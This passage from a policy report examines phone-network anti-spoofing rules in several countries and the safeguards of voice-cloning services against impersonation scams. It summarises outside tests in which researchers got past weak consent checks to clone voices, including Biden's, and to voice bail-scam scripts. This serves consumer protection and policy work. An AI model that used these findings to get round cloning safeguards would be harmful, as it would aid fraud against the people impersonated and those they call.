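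These numbers are small compared with some 4 billion robocalls a month, although one traceback can expose a campaign of millions of calls. The group takes a case only if the source is credible, the traffic appears fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the effort, so a single call to one parent is unlikely to qualify. The trace may also end abroad. A speaker at a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025) said that most illegal robocalls and texts originate overseas, beyond the reach of American police. Regulators in some other countries have concentrated on blocking suspicious foreign calls rather than on call signing.

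A successful traceback also doesn't oblige other companies to act on what they learn. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, cites the phone company SK Teleco, whose traffic other companies kept carrying after learning from repeated tracebacks that it was a source of scam calls.

### Can the FCC cut a phone company off?

The FCC has two ways to make other companies refuse a phone company's calls. One is to remove the company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every phone company must file a certificate and a plan for preventing illegal calls. Other American companies may not accept calls directly from a company that is missing from the database. A removed company therefore loses its business, and the FCC does not have to sue to collect a fine.

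In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries in the Robocall Mitigation Database or explain why it should not remove them. The following August it removed about 1,200. Most of these cases concerned defective paperwork, which does not necessarily mean that a company carried fraudulent calls. The removals also affected call signing. The Governance Authority's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) records that FCC orders in 2025 removed many companies authorised to sign calls and added others.

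Fraud seems to be concentrated among a small number of carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers and 90% to 45. Those 45 are about 0.4% of the 10,872 entries in the carrier database in April 2026. If ZipDX is right, removing a few dozen well-chosen companies would reduce fraud more than removing a thousand careless ones, at least for a while. But replacements appear quickly. Of the 714 companies that turned up in tracebacks in 2024, 275 had never done so before. Anyone can set up a small internet phone company with rented servers and a virtual office, and wholesale calls to American mobiles cost less than a cent a minute.

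The FCC's other method targets particular calls. The agency notifies a phone company that it appears to be carrying illegal traffic, and the company must investigate and report back. If the answer is inadequate, the FCC issues an initial order giving the company a last chance to comply. If it still does not, a final order requires the phone companies that receive calls directly from it to stop accepting them, starting 30 days later.

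The FCC's enforcement procedure can take months, which is too slow to deter an offender who needs a number for only one afternoon. Recorded calls about a "National Tax Relief Program" increased in the three months before the American tax season opened in January 2024. The FCC wrote to Veriwave Telco, the apparent source, on 4 April and received no reply. It issued its initial order on 8 July, well after the season had ended.

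### Did blocking or fining stop the car-warranty calls?

The best-known success for call blocking was against a group of companies, including Sumco Panama, that made more than five billion recorded calls in three months of 2021, urging people to extend their car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC ordered all American phone companies to stop carrying the group's traffic. In August 2023 it fined the group nearly $300 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed.

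The FCC credits its action against the carriers for the 99% drop in calls, which came before the fine. The fine went to the Justice Department for collection in September 2023. In 2024, neither the FCC nor the department collected any penalties under the robocall and spoofing laws. The department has until August 2028 to sue over this fine.

The fine works out at about six cents a call, several times the wholesale price of a short call. It would have made the business unprofitable if the callers had expected to pay it, but they had little reason to expect that. Blocking the calls needed only the cooperation of American phone companies.

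The comparison favours blocking, but the 99% figure has the weaknesses already described, and Ohio's attorney general sued the operators in the same month as the blocking order, which may explain part of the drop. The operation was also unusually easy to block because it sent one message in enormous numbers through a known set of companies. Carriers would have no such pattern to look for when a scammer uses a cloned voice to call one person from a new number.

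### What has the FCC proposed since?

Most of the FCC's recent measures try to keep dishonest customers and companies off the network in the first place.

| Date | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Proposal | Phones that indicate an A grade must also show a verified caller name |
| December 2025 | Adopted | Internet phone companies that already obtain numbers directly must make the same declarations as new applicants |
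| March 2026 | Proposal | Tighter rules on how companies use, report and resell phone numbers |
| April 2026 | Proposal | Stricter know-your-customer checks |
| May 2026 | Proposal | Detailed checks on the companies that pass on calls, and stricter grading |
| 19 November 2026 | Adopted | Chinese state carriers barred from obtaining US numbers directly |

The April proposal comes closest to targeting the impersonator directly. Existing rules require phone companies to know their customers but let them choose how. The FCC asked what identity details the companies should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify, keep and recheck those details. Numeracle objects that phone companies cannot be trusted with this work because their income depends on how many calls they carry. Numeracle sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the argument, but the problem it describes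 is real.

The May proposal extends the idea to phone companies that send calls to other phone companies. Before accepting another company's calls, a phone company would have to collect and verify that company's ownership details, bank information and real business address. It would also have to monitor the traffic and act on warning signs. The current rule is aimed at companies that send a "high volume" of illegal calls. The FCC would delete "high volume", so companies would have to take effective measures against every illegal call. Carriers can hardly meet that standard for live fraud, because they see numbers and call lengths but don't hear what the caller says.

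The FCC also wants to define when an A is justified. A company could give one if it had assigned the number to the customer itself, or if a business customer that assigns numbers to its own users presented a certificate from the company that supplied them. In either case, the company giving the A would also have to complete its customer checks. The Governance Authority would vet companies before issuing tokens, withdraw tokens more readily and report to the FCC every quarter. These changes would make false grades much harder to give, but a fraudster with a properly rented number would still receive an A.

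Many industry objections date from the debate over the October 2025 proposal on caller names:

- Verizon wanted the FCC to concentrate on companies that abuse the system.
- The National Consumer Law Center wanted every company on the route to block calls that it could not establish were legal, which would stop more fraud and also more honest calls.
- Convo, which provides relay calls for Deaf people, feared that its users' calls would get a C and that carriers would block them unjustly.
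- ATIS, the industry body that publishes the signing standards, has argued in a related dispute over older networks that regulators should not simply turn technical standards into law.

The American Bankers Association, whose members' customers are frequent targets, supports the May proposal. The FCC acknowledges that collecting more personal and business data creates risks. Its proposed checks on other phone companies would start at least 12 months after it publishes final rules, so mid-2027 at the earliest.

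### Will the new rules on phone numbers help?

Internet phone companies can get American numbers directly from the numbering administrators instead of buying them from a carrier. The December 2025 rule extended the FCC's required declarations to companies that had gained this access before the declarations were introduced. They must now state, among other things, that they will not knowingly use the numbers for illegal robocalls, spoofing or fraud, according to Mondaq's *FCC Tightens Direct Number Access Rules for VoIP Providers*. A company can still lie, but the FCC can then act against it for the false declaration alone.

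On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, among others, from direct access to U.S. phone numbers. It also restricted internet phone companies that use Huawei and ZTE equipment (KFBK News Radio, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*, 2026). The agency is still considering whether to revoke such companies' existing access. FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the decision as both a security measure and a defence against illegal robocallers.

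The proposed screening for direct access to phone numbers is probably better justified as a security measure than as a way to stop impersonators. Nobody has published how many scam calls use numbers held by the firms it would cover, and the fraudulent traffic that ZipDX and the traceback group describe comes through small internet phone companies, which are easy to replace. *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the draft may also raise costs for honest companies and reduce the savings from direct access. An impersonator needs only one number for an afternoon and can get it from a reseller that has never dealt with the numbering administrators. A strict identity check by that reseller would obstruct impersonators more directly than any of the other measures.

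## Do the phone and text-message rules of other countries work better?

Some countries have done better than the United States at stopping spoofed numbers, with simpler rules than call signing. In Singapore and India, calls that came from abroad but showed a domestic number fell by at least 90% after phone companies began to block them. It is less clear whether fewer people lost money, since scams that began with a phone call were still increasing in Singapore two years after the blocking started. Registers of approved names for text-message senders have a better record, but they cover a small part of the problem.

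### How can phone companies block a spoofed call without a signature?

A call from abroad enters a country through a gateway, a phone company connected to foreign networks. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, explains that the call arrives with two numbers. The network number identifies the line the call comes from, and the presentation number is the one the recipient may see. They usually match, but a call centre that works for several businesses may display the number of the client it is calling for. If a call from a foreign network carries a domestic number, the gateway company has good reason to suspect spoofing and can block the call or hide the number.

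The check needs no help from foreign phone companies and no modern equipment along the route, whereas a lack of both weakens American call signing. The check's main difficulty is with travellers, because a call home from a British mobile in Spain can look the same at the gateway as a call from an offender faking that number.

The rule stops a voice-clone fraudster abroad from displaying the most convincing number, that of the person being impersonated. When a call displays a daughter's number, her mother's phone shows the daughter's name. Like call signing, the rule doesn't stop calls from rented domestic numbers or SIM boxes. It also lets through calls that show foreign numbers.

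### What happened to spoofed calls in Singapore and India?

Singapore's phone companies have verified domestic callers since 2017 and blocked some commonly spoofed official numbers since 2019, according to IMDA, the telecoms regulator. In December 2022 they began to block all spoofed calls from abroad that showed a Singapore landline or mobile number. Calls from abroad displaying the country's +65 code fell by 97%, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. The companies judged 12 million of the 18 million to be spoofed and blocked them. If the other six million were legitimate, nearly all of the 700 million calls in 2022 were probably spoofed.

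IMDA calls this deterrence, and the word fits for this one trick. The 18 million includes blocked calls, so most callers had stopped trying to show a Singapore number, but they had not stopped calling. Over the same nine months the companies blocked more than 300 million calls from foreign numbers, twice as many as a year earlier, and only a small fraction of those can have shown a Singapore number. Either callers had switched to displaying foreign numbers, or the companies had become better at recognising scam traffic.

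India blocks spoofed calls through a central system instead of leaving the work to each company. India's Department of Telecommunications (2026) reports that the system blocked 13.5 million calls in the 24 hours after it began operating on 17 October 2024, and that spoofed calls showing Indian numbers have fallen by nearly 99%. *From Crisis to Coordination*, by the international anti-scam alliance GASA, gives a fall of 90%, to between 400,000 and 500,000 calls a day. Measured from the first day's 13.5 million, the fall to that level is about 97%.

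Scammers made so many calls partly because each one cost so little. Indian phone companies charge foreign ones 65 paise a minute, less than one US cent, to deliver a call. Callers posed as the police, the Reserve Bank or telecom officials. The government could hardly fine the foreign companies that passed on these calls, but it could refuse their traffic. Telangana Today's *International spoof calls* reports that it blocked more than 20 of these companies.

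The department has also disconnected more than 8.8 million mobile connections that software had flagged as suspicious and whose holders then failed a new identity check. These Indian figures all count calls or phone lines. They show that attempts at one kind of spoofing fell, but not whether Indians lost less money.

### Why did Britain put off call signing while France adopted it?

Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, consulted on call signing in April 2023 and decided not to proceed "at this time". It thought that signing could help prevent some harmful calls. But foreign phone companies do not have to follow British rules, so calls from abroad that show foreign numbers would seldom be fully verified. American experience supports this objection, since most foreign calls there can receive only the lowest grade of verification.

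Ofcom has tightened its blocking rules in three steps instead:

- From 15 May 2023, Ofcom (2022) expected phone companies to block calls from abroad that spoofed a British network number. An offender could still use a foreign network number and show the victim a British one.
- In July 2024 it extended the blocking to presentation numbers, with a few exceptions, as Comms Council UK's *Ofcom updated CLI Guidance* (2024) records.
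- In 2026 it dealt with mobile numbers. Calls from abroad that show a British mobile number will appear as withheld, because no British company can verify them.

To protect travellers, mobile companies must route roaming customers' calls through their home network. ISPreview's *Ofcom UK to Restrict Number Spoofing to Tackle Scam Calls from Abroad* (2025) reported that Ofcom planned to give them 12 months to do this, so the change should take full effect in 2027. According to the same article, signing should become more practical once British networks are fully digital.

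The blocking rules are guidance on how to comply with a binding condition, so a company that ignores them risks enforcement action. Their effect is hard to judge. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) cites a survey in which 39% of landline users and 32% of mobile users reported suspicious calls. These figures come from a single measurement about three years after the blocking began, so they don't show whether such calls became less common. They would also include suspicious calls from foreign or rented numbers, which the rules allow.

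France chose call signing, in a system that resembles the American one. A law of 24 July 2020 requires phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers and cut off calls that fail authentication. The companies pass the authentication data along what Arcep, the French regulator, calls a "chain of trust". The roll-out began in October 2024, more than four years after the law.

The first full year of signing, 2025, was disappointing because spoofing continued. Arcep's *Combatting scam calls* (2026) counts more than 19,000 reports of spoofing that year, and announces an enquiry into every company that assigns French numbers, to find out how the spoofed calls got through and whether the companies were obeying the law. Any penalties would come later. Complaints about unwanted or abusive calls and messages rose by 113% in 2025, according to The Connexion's *Reports of scam calls in France more than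 double in a year* (2026), but they include ordinary nuisance calls.

Since 1 January 2026, French phone companies have also had to hide French mobile numbers that they cannot authenticate. France and Britain made different decisions about call signing, but their rules for mobile numbers are now much the same. Calls with hidden numbers still go through, though, and a frightened parent may well answer one.

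### Do registers of sender names stop fake texts?

A text message can show a name in place of a number, such as "myGov" for the Australian government's online service. According to the Australian regulator ACMA, phones group all messages with the same sender name in one thread, so a fake "myGov" text appears beneath the real ones. A scammer can also use such a text to prepare a victim for a call in a cloned voice. Under a register of sender names, only an organisation that has proved its right to a name may use it, and phone companies block or relabel any other text sent under a name.

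Singapore set up a voluntary register of sender names for text messages in March 2022 and made it compulsory on 31 January 2023. Texts from unregistered names are now labelled "Likely-SCAM", according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to almost 4,000 in December 2023. IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* reports that scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, while the register was still voluntary. They fell by a further 70% in the three months after it became compulsory.

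Those periods are short, and phone companies also began scanning texts for scam content in 2022. The longer record is more convincing. In 2021, about 10% of reported scams, or roughly 2,400 cases, began with a text. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* counts 450 such cases, about 1% of the total, although scams of all kinds had risen by 56% since 2021.

The register doesn't explain all of this decline. Cases fell by 65% between 2024 and 2025 alone, after the register had already been compulsory for a year. In the same period the government was prosecuting people who supplied SIM cards to scammers, and the main banks were phasing out one-time passwords sent by text, which had given scammers a reason to send fake bank texts.

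Singapore's government agencies have also shared a single sender name for text messages, "gov.sg", since July 2024. They have sent 391 million messages under it, and MDDI, the digital ministry, says that no scam text has carried the name. Yet scams in which someone posed as a government official more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 cases to 3,363. The scammers mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp.

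Australia's SMS sender ID register went live on 1 July 2026. Phone companies replace an unregistered sender name with "Unverified", and ACMA's *Important information for Australian telcos* (2025) explains that all such messages appear in one thread, separate from genuine messages. Companies must also block messages from Australian firms that have not joined the scheme. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). "Unverified" is a milder warning than "Likely-SCAM", so it does less harm to a small business that forgot to register, but it may also put fewer people on their guard.

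It is too early for results. DLA Piper's *Australia* (2026) gives a baseline of A$13.8 million lost to scam texts in the first nine months of 2025.

### Do fewer spoofed calls mean fewer frauds?

The number of blocked calls, which regulators often report, is a poor measure of how much fraud the rules prevent. Australian phone companies must monitor, trace and block scam traffic under an industry code that has covered calls since December 2020 and texts since July 2022. ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026) counts 109.9 million calls and 41.1 million texts blocked in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 3.8 billion since the rules began. This total rises when companies filter better, but also when scammers make more calls or send more texts. In Singapore, phone companies blocked over 260 million calls in 2025, and 5,477 reported scams began with a call. That is about 47,000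 blocked calls for each of those scams, so a blocked call clearly can't be counted as a prevented fraud.

ACMA's report also lists more than A$3.3 million that phone companies have paid for breaches that let fraudsters steal from customers.

Singapore's police publish data on how offenders first contacted their victims, which allows a better test. The table uses the 2025 brief, the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*, ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The second-half figures are the annual totals minus the first-half figures.

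| Reported scams by first contact | Phone call | Messaging app | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 2,763 | 8,358 | 7,726 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,976 | 6,787 | 7,265 |
| January to June 2025 | 3,206 | 4,731 | 5,883 |
| July to December 2025 | 2,271 | 4,624 | 4,565 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,631 | 4,636 | 4,488 |

Phone scams rose by 44% during 2024, when a rule blocking spoofed local numbers had been in force for more than a year. They then fell by 59% in 18 months with no change to the rule. Blocking alone therefore does not explain the rise or the fall.

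Local SIM cards may explain both. Once a caller abroad can no longer fake a Singapore number, the obvious alternative is to obtain a real one. Police reported in their 2024 brief that syndicates were increasingly using local SIM cards, and seized over 31,000 of them that year. The government then went after the supply:

- From 1 January 2025, giving away a SIM card for use in scams, or registering one fraudulently for somebody else, could bring a fine of S$10,000 or three years in prison. Police arrested 160 people for supplying cards that year.
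- Police and phone companies cut off more than 105,000 scam-related lines in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024.
- From 30 December 2025, courts could also sentence people who supply SIM cards to caning.
- From 28 February 2026, nobody could register more than ten monthly-contract SIM cards.

MDDI (2026) credits measures of this kind for the decline in phone and text scams. The timing supports that view, but in the same months police broke up six syndicates that hosted SIM equipment for callers, banks added delays to large transfers, and the number of subscribers who had chosen to block all foreign calls reached 1.3 million. Without a comparison group, any estimate of how much each contributed to the decline is a guess.

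None of these counts separates out AI-enabled cases. In April 2024 Singapore's law minister said that police did not track deepfake scams (Mothership, 2024), and another minister described complaints about voice cloning in 2023 as "not high".

### Did the fraud move to messaging apps?

Singapore's register covers ordinary texts but not messages sent through Apple's iMessage or Google Messages, which appear on the same screen as texts. By November 2025 police had seen more than 120 cases in which offenders on these services posed as SingPost, the postal company, whose name the register protects. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes how police ordered both companies to stop accounts from imitating government names, with fines of up to S$1 million for refusing. Both companies agreed. The order did not cover couriers,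 and in the first half of 2026 police were still reporting fake delivery messages on iMessage.

The 120 cases are few compared with the fall in text scams, which was 835 cases between 2024 and 2025 alone. On the larger apps, the trend varies from year to year. Cases on messaging apps rose by 22% in 2024, to 15,145, and cases on Telegram nearly doubled. Most of the increase in messaging-app cases must have come from something other than displacement from text messages, because the increase of 2,777 cases is larger than the total number of text scams in 2021.

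Phone scams give a cleaner test of whether scammers move to other channels because they fell so sharply. They dropped by 1,575 cases between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, cases fell by 95 on messaging apps and by 1,395 on social media, and rose by only 33 on online shopping sites. If the callers had simply moved to apps, app cases should have gone up.

Some phone scammers may still have moved to messaging apps. Since June 2024 Singapore has also imposed anti-scam duties on the largest platforms, which may have reduced other scams on the apps while former callers arrived. If cases on messaging apps would otherwise have fallen by 24%, as those on social media did, there would have been about 3,600 instead of 4,636. The difference of roughly 1,000 would equal almost two-thirds of the fall in phone scams. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic,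 but the published figures cannot rule it out.

Scams can also shift from messaging apps to phone calls. After the platform duties began, cases on messaging apps fell by about 3,600 between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while phone scams rose by about 440.

The Singaporean scam most similar to the cloned-daughter call is the "fake friend" scam, in which a caller pretends to be someone the victim knows and asks for money. Reported cases fell from 1,052 in the first half of 2025 to 353 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, cases in which offenders posed as acquaintances on social media or messaging apps rose from 397 to 587, and two-thirds of these came from hijacked WhatsApp accounts. Even if all 190 additional cases were scams that would otherwise have been phone calls, they would explain only part of the 699-case fall. Arrests had already reduced fake friend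 scams before the SIM card law took effect. Police attribute a 39% fall in 2024 to raids with Malaysian police on three syndicates across the border.

Phone rules have some influence on apps, because opening a WhatsApp or Telegram account requires a phone number. Syndicates also used local SIM cards to open these accounts, so a limit on cards makes app fraud more expensive. Signal, which Marco Rubio's impersonator used, hardly appears in the statistics. WhatsApp and Telegram accounted for 91% of the messaging cases in 2025, and an impersonator who seeks information and takes no money may never be counted as a scammer.

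Phone scams fell in Singapore, but fraud against companies rose. Business email compromise increased by 68% in the first half of 2026, to 262 cases, and losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The police's 2025 brief describes a fake-lawyer method much like the one that cost Fideuram €95 million, sometimes with a manipulated Zoom meeting. These offenders probably never depended on spoofed numbers, so their success is poor evidence that the phone rules pushed scammers into other kinds of fraud. But they use AI more visibly than the callers whom Singapore has driven off the phone network, and a telecom regulator can do little to stop them.

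## Can voice-cloning companies keep impersonators out?

Voice-cloning companies can turn away casual offenders, but outside tests since 2024 have found that most services barely try, and determined offenders can use free software instead. The companies' safeguards still matter because refusing to make a clone prevents its use in both phone calls and WhatsApp messages, which rules for phone companies do not cover.

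### What can a cloning service check?

A customer meets the possible safeguards in roughly this order:

1. Identity and payment. The service can ask for an email address, a bank card or an identity document. A card is a cheap way to make users traceable, because a bank has already checked who holds it, though offenders also use stolen cards.
2. Consent. In the weakest version, the user ticks a box. In a stronger one, the speaker reads out a sentence that the service has just chosen, and software compares the words with the sentence and the voice with the sample. An offender is unlikely to find a public video in which the target says that sentence.
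3. Blocked voices. The service compares each sample with the voices of politicians and celebrities and refuses a match. ElevenLabs' list covered hundreds of public figures in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Nobody would think of adding Deborah Del Mastro's daughter.
4. Monitoring. Software scans the typed script for phrases common in scams, and staff review what it flags. This could catch a request for bail money. But it would have missed the call to Del Mastro, in which the clone itself made no demands.
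5. Bans. The company closes the account and may inform the police. A ban achieves little if the offender can open another account under a new email address.
6. Recognition. Some companies offer a tool that tells whether a clip came from their own software, which helps investigators after the call.

### What happened when Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice?

For its March 2025 assessment, Consumer Reports chose six free or cheap voice-cloning products with different safeguards. Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each one using publicly available audio, as any stranger could. The organization's director of technology policy described this method to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025).

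Voices were easy to clone with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which had no technical means of confirming consent and asked users only to state that they had permission. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also opened accounts for anyone who gave a name, an email address or both.

Descript and Resemble AI required customers to speak a set phrase, but NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI's check could not reliably tell a live speaker from a recording. Descript's consent statement was hard to fake without a clone from another service, so even the strictest company's check can be defeated with a clone from a laxer competitor.

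Consumer Reports used a single voice, so its result cannot give a failure rate for the two stronger checks. The other four companies had no check, so one voice was enough to test them. Two tests from the year before had similar results. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden call four months earlier, blocked the American and British politicians but cloned Ursula von der Leyen, Thierry Breton and Emmanuel Macron, according to OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024). The other five tools, including Descript, cloned every voice the researchers tried. A month later Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* found that most of the eight tools it covered made little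 or no effort to confirm consent.

### Which companies have tightened their checks?

Few have, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell.

| Company | Consent check in March 2025 | Known developments since |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box for instant clones | None for instant clones |
| Speechify | Ticked box | Now asks for a script to be read aloud, but does not check the words |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Meta bought the company in July 2025 |
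| Lovo | Ticked box | Filed for bankruptcy in May 2026 |
| Resemble AI | Recording made on the spot | Released a free cloning model that anyone can run |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | None |

The most detailed later test concerns Speechify, a text-to-speech company. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, working with UCLA law students, complained about the company to the FTC and state attorneys general. According to the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), an email address was still enough to open an account. Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud, which looks like the stronger kind of consent check, but its software accepted audio with entirely different words. The only other safeguard was still a box to tick.

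The testers cloned a private person and Joe Biden. They had Speechify's voices read scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild under arrest begs for $5,000 in bail, and had the Biden clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. The software blocked none of these requests. Speechify was advertising that customers could clone anyone's voice "in seconds".

The federation campaigns for stricter rules and wrote the document to persuade regulators, none of which has publicly ruled on it. But anyone with an account can confirm the document's central findings by repeating the test.

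ElevenLabs has more safeguards, but it applies the strictest one, voice verification, only to a product that impersonators have little reason to use. In *Safety*, as it stood in late November 2026, the company promised to vet customers at sign-up, block celebrity and other high-risk voices, and monitor use with software and human reviewers. It requires voice verification only for Professional Voice Cloning, which uses more audio and gives a closer likeness. Its instant service doesn't require verification, yet clones made with that service usually fooled listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues.

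In early 2023, after users made celebrity voices say abusive things, the company limited free accounts to ready-made voices and suggested making every customer read out a sample text, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. By 2025, customers had to pay $5 to clone a voice, but they still didn't have to pass the reading test for instant clones.

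### How many impersonators do the companies catch?

Neither ElevenLabs nor Speechify publishes figures on how it enforces its rules. Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, even a failed attempt to break the rules is a violation, people can use a form to report unauthorised use of their voice, and banned customers can appeal. The company says that it bans persistent or serious violators and refers crimes to the police. Speechify's terms, according to the federation, do not provide for systematic review of what users create, so the company may have no figures to publish.

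In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed for the missing figures. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from returning. She also asked for its estimated success rate in blocking high-risk voices and the number of non-consensual clones it had detected before and after generating them. None of the companies' answers were public by early December.

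Even honest answers would be hard to interpret, because a company that finds fewer of its failures appears to do better. Suppose users try 1,000 times to clone a blocked voice and the software blocks 800 of those attempts, a true success rate of 80%. If staff later find 100 of the 200 clones that got through, the company will calculate its rate as 800 out of 900, or 89%. If they find only 20, the rate becomes 800 out of 820, or 98%.

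Outside testing avoids this problem because the testers know how many attempts they made. A regulator could submit a few hundred volunteers' voices to each service every few months and publish the share that the service cloned without consent. The tests would not show, for example, how many banned customers come back or how many scams used a particular company's voices. Police could help count those scams by running recordings of scam calls through the companies' recognition tools, but few victims record the call.

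### Do open-weight models make company checks pointless?

The main objection to all these safeguards is that an offender can avoid them by using an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it outside the developer's control. The developer then has no account to close and cannot monitor the scripts the offender turns into speech.

Such models were good and easy to find by 2026. Yang and colleagues used one of them, the free tool GPT-SoVITS, for their listening experiment. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, which it says can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. Resemble AI, one of the two companies that did better in the Consumer Reports test, published an open-weight cloning model, Chatterbox, in 2025. The security firm NCC Group, which Hassan cites, found in September 2025 that people with limited skill and money could assemble the tools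 to change their voice into someone else's in real time.

Developers can't withdraw these models once they have published them. Microsoft, which had earlier withheld a cloning system for fear of misuse, published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. The company removed the code within weeks, after finding that people were using the model in ways it had not intended, but by then others had copied the code.

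It is less clear how many offenders use such models. Brookman told the Senate that in the vast majority of the cases he described, scammers used commercially available tools, many of them free or very cheap. He gave no count, and his cases included fake reviews and celebrity adverts as well as cloned relatives. Known cases are also skewed towards commercial tools, because investigators can trace a voice to a company that keeps records and recognises its own output, but not to someone who made the clone at home. Often nobody identifies the tool. In 2025 a court sentenced a Bronx man to four to eight years in prison for his part in a scam that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said they had heard a relative's voice. Hassan's account of the case does not name the software, and prosecutors don't need to identify it to prove theft.

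Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to The Register that open-source software complicates matters but thought it was still worth pushing American companies to do better. The argument is that added obstacles stop people who would not bother to install software themselves. The closest evidence is that few customers of one large attack-for-hire service followed it from PayPal to Bitcoin.

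Stricter checks might have deterred some of the people in the known cases. The magician who cloned Biden's voice did a quick job for $150, and a stricter check might have sent him to another website or persuaded him that the job was not worth the trouble. The Maryland athletics director acted out of a grievance against one person, and an obstacle gives such a person time to reconsider.

Consent checks are less likely to stop professional fraudsters. The Hong Kong romance ring recruited digital media graduates, who would have no difficulty using free software. Price does not discourage such groups either. Speechify's cheapest cloning plan costs $19 a month, billed for a full year, so the $5,400 taken from Del Mastro would pay for more than 23 years of it. In the earlier example of calls that cost $2 and earn $27 on average, a consent check would have to add more than $25 to the cost of each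 call to make the calls unprofitable. A group that runs its own model has to learn how only once, and can spread that effort over thousands of calls.

Consent checks are likely to reduce the number of amateur impersonators more than the amount of money stolen. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers could run a test if a large service introduced a strict check on a known date and shared its earlier counts of suspicious clones, but no company has done so.

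Strict checks also make enforcement harder when they push offenders from commercial services to software on their own computers, which leaves no payment details or stored script for police to request. The effect is limited because police seldom trace a case as far as the cloning tool. Still, a service that checks consent but keeps no records gives up one of its main advantages over free software.

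### Can the law make toolmakers responsible?

American law already gives regulators some power to act against careless voice-cloning companies. The FTC can treat a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The federation argues that Speechify meets all three conditions. The person whose voice is cloned may never have heard of the company, and identity checks are cheap. The federation's case is weakest on injury, because it has no figure for scams committed with Speechify's voices.

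It also accuses Speechify of deception, arguing that its script check misleads customers because it doesn't verify anything. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness, but relying on it as a general policy would have a perverse effect, because a company that promises no safeguards deceives nobody and can be accused only of unfairness.

Speechify could invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The federation argues that this protection doesn't apply because Speechify's own software creates the audio. The company could answer that the customer supplies both the voice and the words. The outcome would matter for other generative AI services, since nearly all of them turn a customer's request into new content.

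A specific rule would avoid some of this argument. In February 2024, when the FTC proposed prohibiting the impersonation of individuals, it also asked whether to make suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their product for unlawful impersonation. That wording could cover a service that ignored repeated complaints. In August 2025, Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, it asked the agency to "recommence" work on the rule, which suggests that work had stopped. No final rule has been reported since.

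The FTC has also retreated from a similar case. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce unlimited fake reviews, for supplying the means of deception. In December 2025 it set aside the order, saying the order burdened AI innovation. Winters (2026) told the Senate's committee on ageing in July 2026 that the executive branch was unwilling to hold technology companies accountable. Winters works for the federation that filed the Speechify complaint, but the Rytr decision supports the claim.

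Some states and members of Congress have tried to make toolmakers liable. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice. It allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide, with liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress appears not to have passed it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes by then.

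The word "primary" limits both. Cloning services also narrate books, dub films and restore speech to people who have lost it, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that unauthorised copying is not their main purpose. The federation still invokes the ELVIS Act against Speechify, relying partly on the company's marketing. No court appears to have decided how the tool provision applies to a general cloning service. The FTC's "reason to know" test would fit such services better because it depends on how a company responds to misuse.

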